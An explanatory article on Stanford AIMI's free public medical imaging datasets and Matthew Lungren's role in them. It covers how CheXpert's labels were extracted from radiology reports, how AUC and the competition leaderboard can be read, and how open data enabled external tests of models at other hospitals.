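# Matthew Lungren and Stanford AIMI's free public medical imaging datasets

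## The Stanford program, Lungren's part in it and the reasons given for it

Stanford University's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) publishes collections of X-rays, scans and ultrasound videos from Stanford's hospitals and clinics. Researchers anywhere can download them free for non-commercial work. Before release, the center de-identifies the images by removing names and other details that link them to patients. Its best-known collection, CheXpert, came out in January 2019 and holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. Matthew Lungren, a radiologist who co-founded the center, proposed sharing the images and co-wrote several of the papers on the datasets.

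### Labels, test sets and scores

An imaging model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one to detect fluid around the lungs, developers give it a chest X-ray, compare its output with a recorded answer, called a label, and adjust the values slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over thousands of images, and cannot start this kind of training without labels.

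Specialists usually supply the labels. Radiologists marked each of 14,863 bone and joint studies as normal or abnormal for *MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). For the 1,370 knee exams in Stanford AIMI's *MRNet*, people extracted the labels by hand from clinical reports. The more than 10,000 heart videos in Stanford AIMI's *EchoNet-Dynamic Cardiac Ultrasound* come with outlines of the main pumping chamber, which a sonographer drew and a cardiologist reviewed. Acquiring or creating an annotated dataset can cost millions of dollars, according to *The Open-Source Movement Comes to Medical Datasets* (2021), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

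Developers then divide the labeled images into three groups. In Stanford AIMI's *SKM-TEA Knee MRI*, for example, 86 of the 155 scans form the training set, which developers use to fit the model. Another 33 form the validation set, which they use to compare versions of the model and pick one. The last 36 form the test set, which they keep aside to score the version they picked. They need separate images for this because a model can memorize its training images, and because the chosen version's score on the validation set is partly luck.

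A common score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one random image that shows the finding and one that does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the first image the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Suppose a model scores two X-rays with fluid at 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each X-ray that shows fluid with each one that doesn't makes six pairs. The model ranks all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking. A hospital still has to choose the score above which the model raises an alarm, and a model with a high AUC can do badly if that cutoff is poorly chosen.

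A model that scores well on a test set from the hospital that supplied its training data may do worse elsewhere, because scanners and patients differ from place to place. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the validation set. On PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data, researchers call external validation a critical step for models that detect blood clots in the lungs, and add that few large public datasets have the labels it needs. Reproducibility means that people outside the team can obtain the original result again from the same data and code. Outsiders can do neither check unless a hospital releases its images.

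### Why hospitals keep the images

Most hospitals do not share their imaging data. Langlotz, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute this largely to privacy in *Developing a Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a paper by the center's leaders with Lungren among the authors. They write that AI-ready medical data are scarce outside secured repositories, whereas AI in other fields developed using open software and open data. The Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA*, a data-sharing project at Harvard Medical School, also cites vendor lock-in, where a supplier's system makes it hard to move data elsewhere, and the upfront cost of the infrastructure.

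Stanford had already paid much of that cost. Langlotz and colleagues write that the center helped move all of the hospital's radiology data since 2011 into a research repository that links the images to patients' health records. It also helped build tools for selecting groups of patients and de-identifying images and text. A hospital without such a system would have to spend much more before it could release any scans, however willing its doctors were.

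### The center and Lungren

The center opened in 2018 with money from Stanford's departments of radiology, pathology and medicine. Lungren had joined the Stanford faculty in 2014 as a pediatric interventional radiologist, a doctor who uses imaging to guide procedures on children. His Stanford faculty profile, *Matthew Lungren*, described him in November 2026 as a co-founder and former co-director of the center who held a radiology professorship through 2021. He then moved into industry. An older Microsoft biography says he worked on business development for clinical machine learning at Amazon Web Services. At Microsoft he became chief scientific officer for health and life sciences.

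Lungren's Stanford profile now describes his Microsoft posts in the past tense. He is currently an adjunct professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, holds a part-time clinical appointment at the University of California, San Francisco, and does board and advisory work for medical technology and other health organizations.

Curtis Langlotz, the radiologist who directs the center, credits Lungren with proposing the open datasets. In Stanford University's *Academic institutions are where most of the progress will be made* (November 2025), he recalled that when the center started in 2018, Lungren suggested making the data widely available under a non-commercial license. He said the approvals took "a couple of years", after which the center released its first dataset, CheXpert.

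These dates are hard to reconcile. The CheXpert paper went online on 21 January 2019, at most about thirteen months after the center was founded. Work on the approvals may have begun before then, as Stanford University's June 2026 version of Lungren's profile credits him with a clinical AI research program that helped bring the center about. Langlotz may instead have meant the approvals for the whole sharing program, which could have continued after CheXpert was released. The university also edited and condensed the interview, which could have merged two events.

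The phrase "first dataset" also needs qualification. *Training Algorithms to Read X-Rays* (McLaughlin, 2018) notes that the Stanford Machine Learning Group, a separate research team, had already published the MURA bone X-rays by May 2018. Ridley, in *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI*, credits the same group with releasing CheXpert. Lungren was a senior co-author of the MURA paper, so he was helping to publish images before the center had a program for it. That makes Langlotz's account of who made the suggestion more plausible, though it is still one colleague's recollection seven years later.

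### The argument for open data

Lungren gave his own reasons in the August 2021 Stanford HAI article that announced a new platform for the datasets. He called medical data "a public good" that should be open to researchers anywhere in the world. He welcomed the work corporations were doing but warned that if companies amass data and "lock it down", they will be the only ones who can innovate, and computer scientists and clinicians elsewhere will lose the chance to contribute.

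The article's writer, Edmund Andrews, gives two further reasons, which he does not attribute to Lungren. Free data would let researchers study niche problems that large corporations might overlook, such as conditions that affect particular communities. It would also help them find hidden bias. Andrews explains that some models are more accurate for certain groups of patients than for others, mainly because their developers trained them on data from patients in one location. Stanford AIMI today also gives reproducibility as a reason, in *AIMI Shared Datasets*, but the article does not mention it.

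Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can keep others out. Medical images meet only the first condition, because copying a scan does not use it up, but a hospital can deny others access and usually does. Lungren's phrase therefore works better as a claim about how hospitals ought to treat their data.

His warning about companies seems too strongly worded, because hospitals hold the original images. Langlotz and colleagues themselves stress that academic medical centers can produce and label the data they need. The warning does apply to computer science groups without a hospital partner, which may be unable to work on these problems unless someone publishes the images.

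The point about bias is sound, but Stanford cannot supply all the necessary data alone. Andrews's version depends on datasets "from many different communities". The center asks its users to print an acknowledgment listing four sources of images, all in Stanford's own network of hospitals and clinics. Researchers can use these images to compare groups of Stanford patients or to test a model from somewhere else, but they need another hospital's data to find out how a Stanford-trained model performs on patients in another region.

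### What the center has released

Stanford AIMI's collections vary widely in size and in what comes with the images. *BrainMetShare* has only 156 brain studies, all of patients whose cancer had spread to the brain, but radiologists outlined the tumors in 105 of them. *CheXpert Plus* pairs chest X-rays with the radiologists' written reports. The *INSPECT Multimodal Dataset for Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis and Prognosis* pairs chest scans with health records and covers 19,438 patients, though the 2023 paper by Huang, Huo and colleagues, including Lungren, gives 19,402. *Merlin Plus* adds annotations to Merlin, a set of abdominal CT scans. Merlin is also the name of a model that a Stanford-led team published in *Nature* in March 2026. According to NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans*, the team trained it on more than 15,000 abdominal scans and tested it on more than 50,000 from other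 hospitals and public datasets.

The table gives a selection, with the year of the main paper. A dash marks a role that is unconfirmed.

| Dataset | Body part | Type of scan | Size | Year | Lungren's role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MURA | Bones and joints | X-ray | 40,561 images | 2017 | Senior co-author | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| MRNet | Knee | MRI | 1,370 exams | 2018 | — | Stanford AIMI |
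| CheXpert | Chest | X-ray | 224,316 images | 2019 | Co-author | Ridley |
| BrainMetShare | Brain | MRI | 156 studies | 2019 | Not on the named team | Stanford AIMI |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | Heart | Ultrasound | Over 10,000 videos | 2020 | — | Stanford AIMI |
| INSPECT | Chest | CT | 23,248 scans | 2023 | Co-author | PhysioNet |
| CheXpert Plus | Chest | X-ray with report | 223,462 pairs | 2024 | — | Stanford AIMI |
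| Merlin | Abdomen and pelvis | CT | 25,494 scans | 2026 | — | *Merlin Plus* |

The Radiological Society of North America's catalog entry for CheXpert also lists Lungren as an author (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2025, *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset*). He co-wrote the 2022 paper behind another heart ultrasound collection, EchoNet-LVH, which Stanford University researchers share through the center. Sharing now includes patient records as well as images. Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI* presents INSPECT with two other free sets of patient records, EHRSHOT and MedAlign.

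In 2021 the center and Microsoft's AI for Health program launched a shared platform for the datasets on Microsoft's Azure cloud, as HealthExec reported in *Envisioning a world of big, AI-ready—and free—healthcare data*. They planned to offer images from institutions around the world, a hub for sharing research, rented computing power and, later, a stock of ready-made models. The center now sends researchers to Redivis, a data-hosting service, to browse and download the datasets. Some links elsewhere, including the one for Merlin, still lead to the old Azure address.

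### The forecast and the count

At the 2021 launch, the center had nine datasets with more than 1 million images. Stanford HAI paraphrased Lungren as expecting "that number" to double within a year. *Stanford, Microsoft unveil dataset platform for AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, used the words "more than double". Neither version makes clear whether he meant the images or the datasets.

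The number of images seems to have shrunk even though the number of datasets more than doubled. Langlotz and colleagues counted just over 384,000 images in 20 datasets in December 2024, well under half the earlier number of images.

The most likely explanation is a change of unit. A CT or MRI exam is a stack of flat pictures called slices, and one can count either the stacks or the slices. *Stanford AIMI Coronary Calcium (COCA) dataset* (Liu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the center's heart collections as both 787 three-dimensional images and 39,281 slices, with 27 to 156 slices per scan. Even at 27 slices per scan, INSPECT's 23,248 scans would come to about 628,000 images, far above the 2024 total for all the datasets. So if INSPECT was among the 20 datasets, the 2024 figure cannot be a count of slices.

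It looks much more like a count of whole exams. On that basis, the datasets in the table add up to roughly 330,000, counting CheXpert and CheXpert Plus once and including COCA, the SKM-TEA knee scans and the 7,643 children's heart videos in Stanford AIMI's *EchoNet Pediatric*. The 2021 figure is harder to reach that way. CheXpert and MURA together supply about 265,000 images, which would leave some 735,000 for the other seven datasets. Slices or video frames could easily make up the difference.

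It is unknown whether the number of images ever doubled, because neither source defines an image and the two may cover different datasets. Stanford HAI wrote in 2021 of datasets that the center had "acquired", while the 2024 paper counts what the program had released.

The number of datasets more than doubled, from nine in 2021 to 20 by the end of 2024, but there is no evidence that it doubled within Lungren's one-year timeframe. In November 2026, Stanford AIMI counted more than 32 datasets, a total that includes clinical datasets of all kinds.

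## How CheXpert was labeled and turned into a shared test

Labeling all of CheXpert's X-rays by hand would have taken radiologists a very long time, so Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that took the labels for nearly all the images from existing reports. Stanford radiologists had written these reports during routine care between October 2002 and July 2017. Radiologists labeled only two small sets by looking at the images.

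Two years later, Lungren helped write a fuller description of the dataset, *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021). It lists 223,414 images from 64,540 patients in the training set, 234 images from 200 patients in the validation set and 668 images from 500 patients in the test set. No patient appears in more than one set.

### From a report to 14 labels

A radiologist first reviewed 1,000 reports to see what a program could reliably extract. The team then chose 14 observations that were common in the reports and mattered clinically. Twelve are abnormalities, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. The other two are "Support Devices", which covers tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". Pneumonia fits the list less well because doctors diagnose it partly from symptoms, but the team kept it for images that suggested an infection.

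The labeler searches each report's Impression section, where the radiologist sums up the study, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to class each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It checks first for some expressions of doubt, then for negation, then for other expressions of doubt, and classes whatever remains as positive. If it checked for negation first, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would match a rule for "exclude" and be classed as negative.

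A report can mention the same observation several times, so the program combines the mentions into one label. The label is 1 if any mention is positive, -1 if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and 0 if all are negative. If the report doesn't mention the observation, the label stays blank.

Take an invented report: "Possible left effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is stable." The published rules give these labels:

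| Words in the report | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Possible left effusion | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | -1 |
| No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 0 |
| Heart size is stable | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | -1 |
| No mention | The other 11 observations | Blank |

The program marks nothing as 1. A heart described as stable could be normal or enlarged, and Irvin and colleagues use this phrase as an example of ambiguity. The program leaves "No Finding" blank because it assigns that label only when no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

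Irvin and colleagues divide the training labels into only three classes in their table, and these add up to 100%, so they must be counting blanks as negative. For atelectasis, or partial lung collapse, Garbin and colleagues find 1,328 images with an explicit negative and 154,971 with no mention. More than 99% of the atelectasis negatives therefore come from radiology reports that didn't mention the condition.

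To check the labeler, two radiologists labeled another 1,000 reports and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team scored the labeler with F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Averaged over the observations, the labeler scored 0.948 for finding mentions, 0.899 for recognizing negatives and 0.770 for recognizing uncertainty. An earlier labeler from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did worse on every observation that both covered. For uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, the NIH labeler scored 0.167 and the new one scored 0.762.

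### Training on "maybe"

In the training set, 15.1% of images have an uncertain label for atelectasis and 14.9% have a positive one. Counting the uncertain images as positive would double the number of positive examples, while counting them as negative would teach the model the opposite lesson from the same 33,739 images. Irvin and colleagues compared five approaches:

- U-Ignore skips the uncertain labels.
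- U-Zeros counts them as negative.
- U-Ones counts them as positive.
- U-SelfTrained trains a model with U-Ignore, then replaces each uncertain label with the probability that this model predicts.
- U-MultiClass makes "uncertain" a third possible answer during training. When scoring a new image, it uses only the probabilities for positive and negative.

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For one image under U-Ignore, the loss is

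L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label, p is the model's probability that the finding is present, and the sum covers only observations labeled 0 or 1. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. An uncertain label adds nothing, so the model learns nothing from it.

On the validation set, U-Ones reached an AUC of 0.858 for atelectasis, compared with 0.811 for U-Zeros. The team's explanation is that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually think it is there. For cardiomegaly, U-MultiClass scored 0.854 and U-Ignore 0.828. Many of the uncertain cases were borderline, so skipping them probably removed the hardest examples from training.

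The differences for the other three findings tested were small enough to be due to chance. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, U-Ones had the lowest score. Reports often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain, and the radiologists who looked at the images often decided that only atelectasis was present. One rule would therefore suit some findings poorly, so the team picked an approach for each. It based these choices on only 200 patients, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the U-Ones atelectasis score ran from 0.806 to 0.910.

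### Five radiologists against three

The test set has one study from each of 500 patients. Eight radiologists separately marked every observation as present, probably present, probably absent or absent, and the team reduced these answers to yes or no. The majority vote of five of the radiologists became the reference standard, and the team compared the other three with the model.

A radiologist who answers yes or no has one rate of detection and one rate of false alarms. A model gives a score, so its developers can trade one rate against the other by moving the cutoff, which traces out a curve. The model beats a radiologist if some cutoff catches more true cases with the same rate of false alarms. Irvin and colleagues reported these results for their baseline:

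| Finding | Baseline's AUC | Compared with the three radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.97 | Better than all three |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | At least 0.90 | Better than all three |
| Cardiomegaly | At least 0.90 | Better than all three |
| Consolidation | At least 0.90 | Better than two |
| Atelectasis | 0.85 | Worse than all three |

When the three radiologists voted together, they did better than the model even on effusion, edema and cardiomegaly. The team ran no statistical tests on these differences. It also gave the radiologists no patient history or earlier X-rays, which they normally have and which improve their accuracy. The results support the claim that the model matched individual radiologists at reading isolated images for some findings, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

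### Reading the leaderboard

Stanford's Machine Learning Group created a public competition using the test, as it did for MURA and the MRNet knee scans. Entrants trained models on the public images, and the organizers scored the models on the hidden test set. The leaderboard ranks more than 200 entries by average AUC across the five findings.

Stanford's baseline scored 0.907 in January 2019. A little over seven months later, on 1 September 2019, Vingroup Big Data Institute reached 0.930 with the method from *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019). The leaderboard has entries up to November 2022, but none improved on that score to three decimal places. The top entry, DeepAUC, also scored 0.930, in August 2020.

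Five entries sit just behind at 0.929. To judge whether a gap of 0.001 means anything, one needs to know how much an AUC would change with a different sample of patients. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an approximate standard error:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)}

Here A is the AUC, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Suppose that A is 0.93 and that 150 of the 500 patients have the finding. Then Q₁ is about 0.869 and Q₂ about 0.896, and

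SE = √[(0.065 + 0.635 + 10.948) / 52,500] ≈ 0.015

The 95% interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.96. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports 153 positives for atelectasis and 151 for cardiomegaly, so the assumption of 150 is close for both. Edema has 78, which raises the standard error to about 0.020. Consolidation has fewer than 50, so its standard error would be above 0.025.

The error in comparing two entries is smaller than these figures suggest. Both models are tested on the same patients, so an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) describes how to account for this. Averaging over five findings also cancels some of the error. As a rough illustration, if the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.9 and the five findings vary independently, the standard error of the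 difference between their mean AUCs is 0.015 × √0.2 / √5, or about 0.003. That is still three times the gap between the leaders, so their order is close to arbitrary. The rise of 0.023 since the baseline is much larger and probably reflects a real improvement.

The winning score is probably a little too high all the same, because several teams entered many versions of their models.

The leaderboard also shows how many of the three radiologists each model beat, apparently averaged over the five findings. DeepAUC scores 2.8, while the entries in 11th and 15th place score the maximum of 3.0. A hospital that cared most about the comparison with radiologists might have preferred one of those. The baseline is listed at 1.8, although its results by finding would give 2.2. The organizers don't explain the difference.

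### What changed when the test became public

The organizers were still withholding the test set in May 2021. They have since closed the competition and published the test labels, along with links to the images. Anyone can now score a model without asking Stanford and see which images the model got wrong. Researchers can also study how much the radiologists disagreed. RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019) describes reusing the eight sets of answers for this purpose. The radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time on pneumothorax and support devices, but much less often on pneumonia and consolidation.

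The drawback is that developers can now treat the 500 patients as a second validation set, trying dozens of versions and reporting the best. A new paper that reports 0.935 on this test has not clearly beaten the leaderboard's 0.930, because nobody outside the team knows how often the team checked its models against the test labels.

### When the report and the image disagree

The most serious criticism of datasets like CheXpert is that their training labels come from radiology reports, which doctors write for other doctors and which may leave out plainly visible findings. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), a radiologist checked about 700 images each from Stanford's MURA and the NIH's ChestX-ray14, whose labels also came from reports.

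ChestX-ray14's creators had estimated that 100% of their positive labels for cardiomegaly were right, but Oakden-Rayner could confirm 70% under lenient rules and 52% under rules closer to clinical practice. Most images labeled with emphysema, a lung disease, instead showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. In the pneumothorax group, 80% of the patients already had a chest drain, so a model could score well by learning to detect drains.

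MURA's normal-or-abnormal labels were more accurate, because radiologists had assigned them while reading the images. But they had labeled only 60% of cases with degenerative joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. Oakden-Rayner suspects that many radiologists took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. All these figures depend on one radiologist's reading of reduced-quality images, so some of the errors may be ordinary differences of opinion.

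Jain and colleagues, including Lungren, later found a similar problem in CheXpert, which Oakden-Rayner had not examined. For the 500 test studies, they compared the five-radiologist vote on the images with the labels that another radiologist assigned from the reports' Impression sections alone. Agreement was poor, with an average kappa between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they treated uncertain labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 151 patients whose images showed an enlarged heart, 101 had a negative label from the report. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention a large heart unless something has changed.

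Pleural effusion showed the opposite pattern. In 65 cases the report label was positive and the image label was negative, partly because the original radiologist could see earlier X-rays and was following a shrinking effusion. The image label is not obviously better in such cases. Some of the other disagreements come from the instructions, which required radiologists labeling reports, but not those labeling images, to leave a general category blank if they had marked a more specific one.

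CheXpert's test set addresses part of the criticism. Oakden-Rayner worried most about models that reproduce faulty labels and then score well on a test with the same faults. Five radiologists labeled CheXpert's test images by eye, so a model that copies the reports' mistakes loses points. On every finding except atelectasis, the baseline model did at least as well on this test as report labels, the kind it was trained on, even when Irvin and colleagues resolved every uncertain label in the labels' favor. A model can average out random errors over 200,000 images, but not consistent ones, such as those from habitually leaving large hearts out of intensive care reports.

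### Two better labelers

Lungren also co-wrote papers on two replacements for the labeler. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained the first, a language model called CheXbert, on the old labeler's output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. They enlarged this second set by translating the reports into German and back, which reworded them but kept the same labels. On 687 reports from another hospital's collection, MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert had an F1 score of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the old labeler and 0.805 for a radiologist.

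Much of the benefit comes from dropping rigid rules. The old program labeled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture. A language model trained only on that program's labels classified the phrase correctly and could also handle misspellings such as "cariomegaly". But Smit and colleagues measured agreement with reports, and CheXbert can't recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down.

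Jain and colleagues built a labeler, VisualCheXbert, to predict from the report what a radiologist would see in the image. Hand-labeling enough images would have cost too much, so they used an imaging model's predictions in place of a radiologist's answers. Measured against the five-radiologist vote, VisualCheXbert's average F1 over eight observations was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the old labeler.

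Nearly half of that gain comes from one observation, an enlarged central chest area, where the labeling instructions had caused much of the disagreement. The improvements for edema and effusion were indistinguishable from zero. Jain and colleagues also tried a simple statistical correction to the old labeler's output, and this alone brought its score to 0.65. They fitted the final adjustment for both methods on the test patients, leaving out one at a time, so the scores may not carry over to reports written elsewhere.

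### A datasheet for users

Oakden-Rayner considered poor documentation a bigger limitation of these datasets than the labels, since many users are computer scientists who can't judge an X-ray. In a 2021 paper, Garbin and colleagues tried to fix this for CheXpert by writing a datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions about why a dataset exists, how people made it and what it is unsuitable for. Some of the questions concern consent and privacy.

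Many of the answers would affect how a careful developer used the images. All the images come from one hospital, and the files don't record which X-ray machine took each one. The training set includes only three infants and 328 teenagers, so a model trained on it may fail on children. About 15% of the patients supply half of the images, which makes the dataset less varied than its size suggests. Garbin and colleagues state that the dataset is not suitable for diagnosis. They also list derived work such as CheXphoto, a set of smartphone photos and altered copies of the X-rays.

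The datasheet appeared more than two years after the images, and by then people had used 6,430 different email addresses to download them. Garbin and colleagues announce eleven abnormalities but list twelve, which is harmless. More importantly, they give no figures for how often reports and images disagree, though they acknowledge that extracting labels from text is imprecise and mention VisualCheXbert. A developer who relied on the datasheet alone would not learn that labels drawn from reports had missed two-thirds of the enlarged hearts in the test set.

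## Using open data to check results and test models at other hospitals

CheXpert's public test covers only Stanford patients. Stanford AIMI claims more broadly that its datasets support "transparent, reproducible research" and speed up the evaluation of new methods. After a 2018 workshop, Lungren, Langlotz and others wrote a research roadmap that called for more public, validated and reusable datasets for evaluating algorithms, according to RSNA's *Radiology Publishes Roadmap for AI in Medical Imaging* (2019). *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* (2020), which Lungren co-wrote, warns that most groups have only small samples from small areas and that the resulting algorithms generalize poorly.

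Outsiders can use open images to repeat a published result, to audit a dataset or model for faults its makers missed, or to test a finished model on another hospital's patients. A model can still fail at another hospital even if its published result repeats exactly, and an audit can find a fault without showing how many patients it would harm.

### Repeating a result

Few radiology papers allow even the simplest of these checks. Only 12% of radiology articles share their primary data, although 47% are free to read, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*, a report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. Most imaging journals (82%) have a data-sharing policy, but almost none require sharing. The article doesn't name the study behind these figures, so they are only a rough guide. According to the article, some journals also reject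 repeat studies as unoriginal, and industry funders rarely ask for a sharing plan.

Repeating a result usually takes the original code as well as the images. Stanford AIMI releases code and models with many of its datasets. In the CheXpert competition, teams submitted working code through CodaLab, an online platform for repeatable computing. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used this code to rerun ten of the leading models on new images just by swapping the test files.

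### A pneumonia model that recognized the hospital

Public NIH images allowed a team outside Stanford to rebuild one of its models and try the design elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced CheXNet, which Rajpurkar's group had trained on those images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. These were the AUCs for pneumonia:

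| Training images | New patients, same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | — | 0.815 |

Each model trained on one hospital's data did clearly worse at the other large hospital. In Indiana the drops were small enough to be due to chance, but that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real decline.

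When tested on one hospital's images at a time, the model trained on both hospitals did about as well as the single-hospital models, scoring 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. Most of its large advantage on the combined images came from telling the hospitals apart. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model could do better on the combined set by rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia. A separate network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two.

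The value of this shortcut follows from the definition of the AUC. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the remaining images that come from the NIH. With ties counting as half,

AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b) / 2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images, so a is about 0.915. The NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 other images, so b is about 0.799. The AUC is therefore about 0.857 without any information about the patient's lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

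They confirmed the explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test images from those hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital, the model scored higher on those hospitals' images but not on Indiana's.

Some of the drop between hospitals may have come from the labels. Different programs labeled the NIH's and Mount Sinai's images, while people labeled Indiana's from the reports. A model can score lower at a new hospital because the images there were labeled differently, even if it reads them equally well.

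### Matching labels in Boston and California

CheXpert's patients all came from one hospital, so the dataset can serve as an external test only for models trained elsewhere. A model trained on CheXpert needs testing on patients from other hospitals, preferably with labels that mean the same thing as CheXpert's.

MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of 377,110 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, met both needs. Lungren co-wrote the paper on its labeled version, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues), which appeared in January 2019, the same month as CheXpert. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), MIMIC-CXR's labels come from CheXpert's labeler and a similar tool called NegBio. Developers could train a model on the Stanford X-rays and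 test it on the Boston ones, or the reverse, without reconciling two sets of definitions. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) notes that the dataset also has official training, validation and test sets, which make models easier to compare.

However, both datasets can have the same label errors. If reports at both hospitals leave out enlarged hearts, a model that has learned to overlook them will score well at both.

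### Recognizing race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used the two datasets to audit what models can learn from an X-ray besides disease. Lungren was a co-author, as was Oakden-Rayner, the critic of report-based labels. They trained models to predict the race that patients had reported, which radiologists generally thought impossible from an image. The team also used three other public collections, covering chest CT scans and hand X-rays, and private images from Emory University. The chest X-ray models transferred well in both directions:

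| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, Asian patients | AUC, Black patients | AUC, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |

A quirk of one hospital's scanners could not easily explain these results, and other obvious explanations also failed. In CheXpert, body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the disease labels reached no more than 0.57. In Emory's data, age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. Models did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with all of it, and they could still predict race after filtering made the image unrecognizable as an X-ray. The team never identified what information the models were using.

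The result may not apply to every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes heart ultrasound models that predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between institutions. Those models seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues go too far when they write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognize race to produce different outcomes for different groups. They acknowledge that their work established no new disparities. Earlier research found that chest X-ray models wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Recognizing race could contribute to this, but Gichoya and colleagues did not test the link. Their advice to check a model's accuracy separately by race, sex and age makes sense whatever the cause. CheXpert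 is of limited use for these checks because only 4.8% of its patients are recorded as Black and the race of 28.2% is unknown.

### Competition models on NIH patients

CheXpedition, by Rajpurkar and colleagues with Lungren as senior author, tested ten models from the CheXpert competition on 420 NIH X-rays. Their mean AUC across the competition's five findings was 0.897, compared with 0.924 on Stanford's test set. With cutoffs set to match the radiologists' false-alarm rates, the models detected 75% of atelectasis cases, compared with 65% for the radiologists, and 62% of cardiomegaly cases, compared with 49%. The models and radiologists performed nearly equally on edema and consolidation.

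The team also tested the models on tuberculosis, which CheXpert doesn't label, by using each model's consolidation score as a stand-in. The average AUC was 0.851 across two public datasets, from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States. Rajpurkar and colleagues call this competitive with models trained specifically for tuberculosis, but the ones they cite scored between 0.81 and 0.99. The result is impressive for models trained without tuberculosis labels, though a clinic would have better options among the specialized models.

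A follow-up by Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, again with Lungren, compared eight competition models with radiologists at both hospitals. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which judges yes-or-no answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. Perfect answers give 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

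| Finding | Stanford, models | Stanford, radiologists | NIH, models | NIH, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
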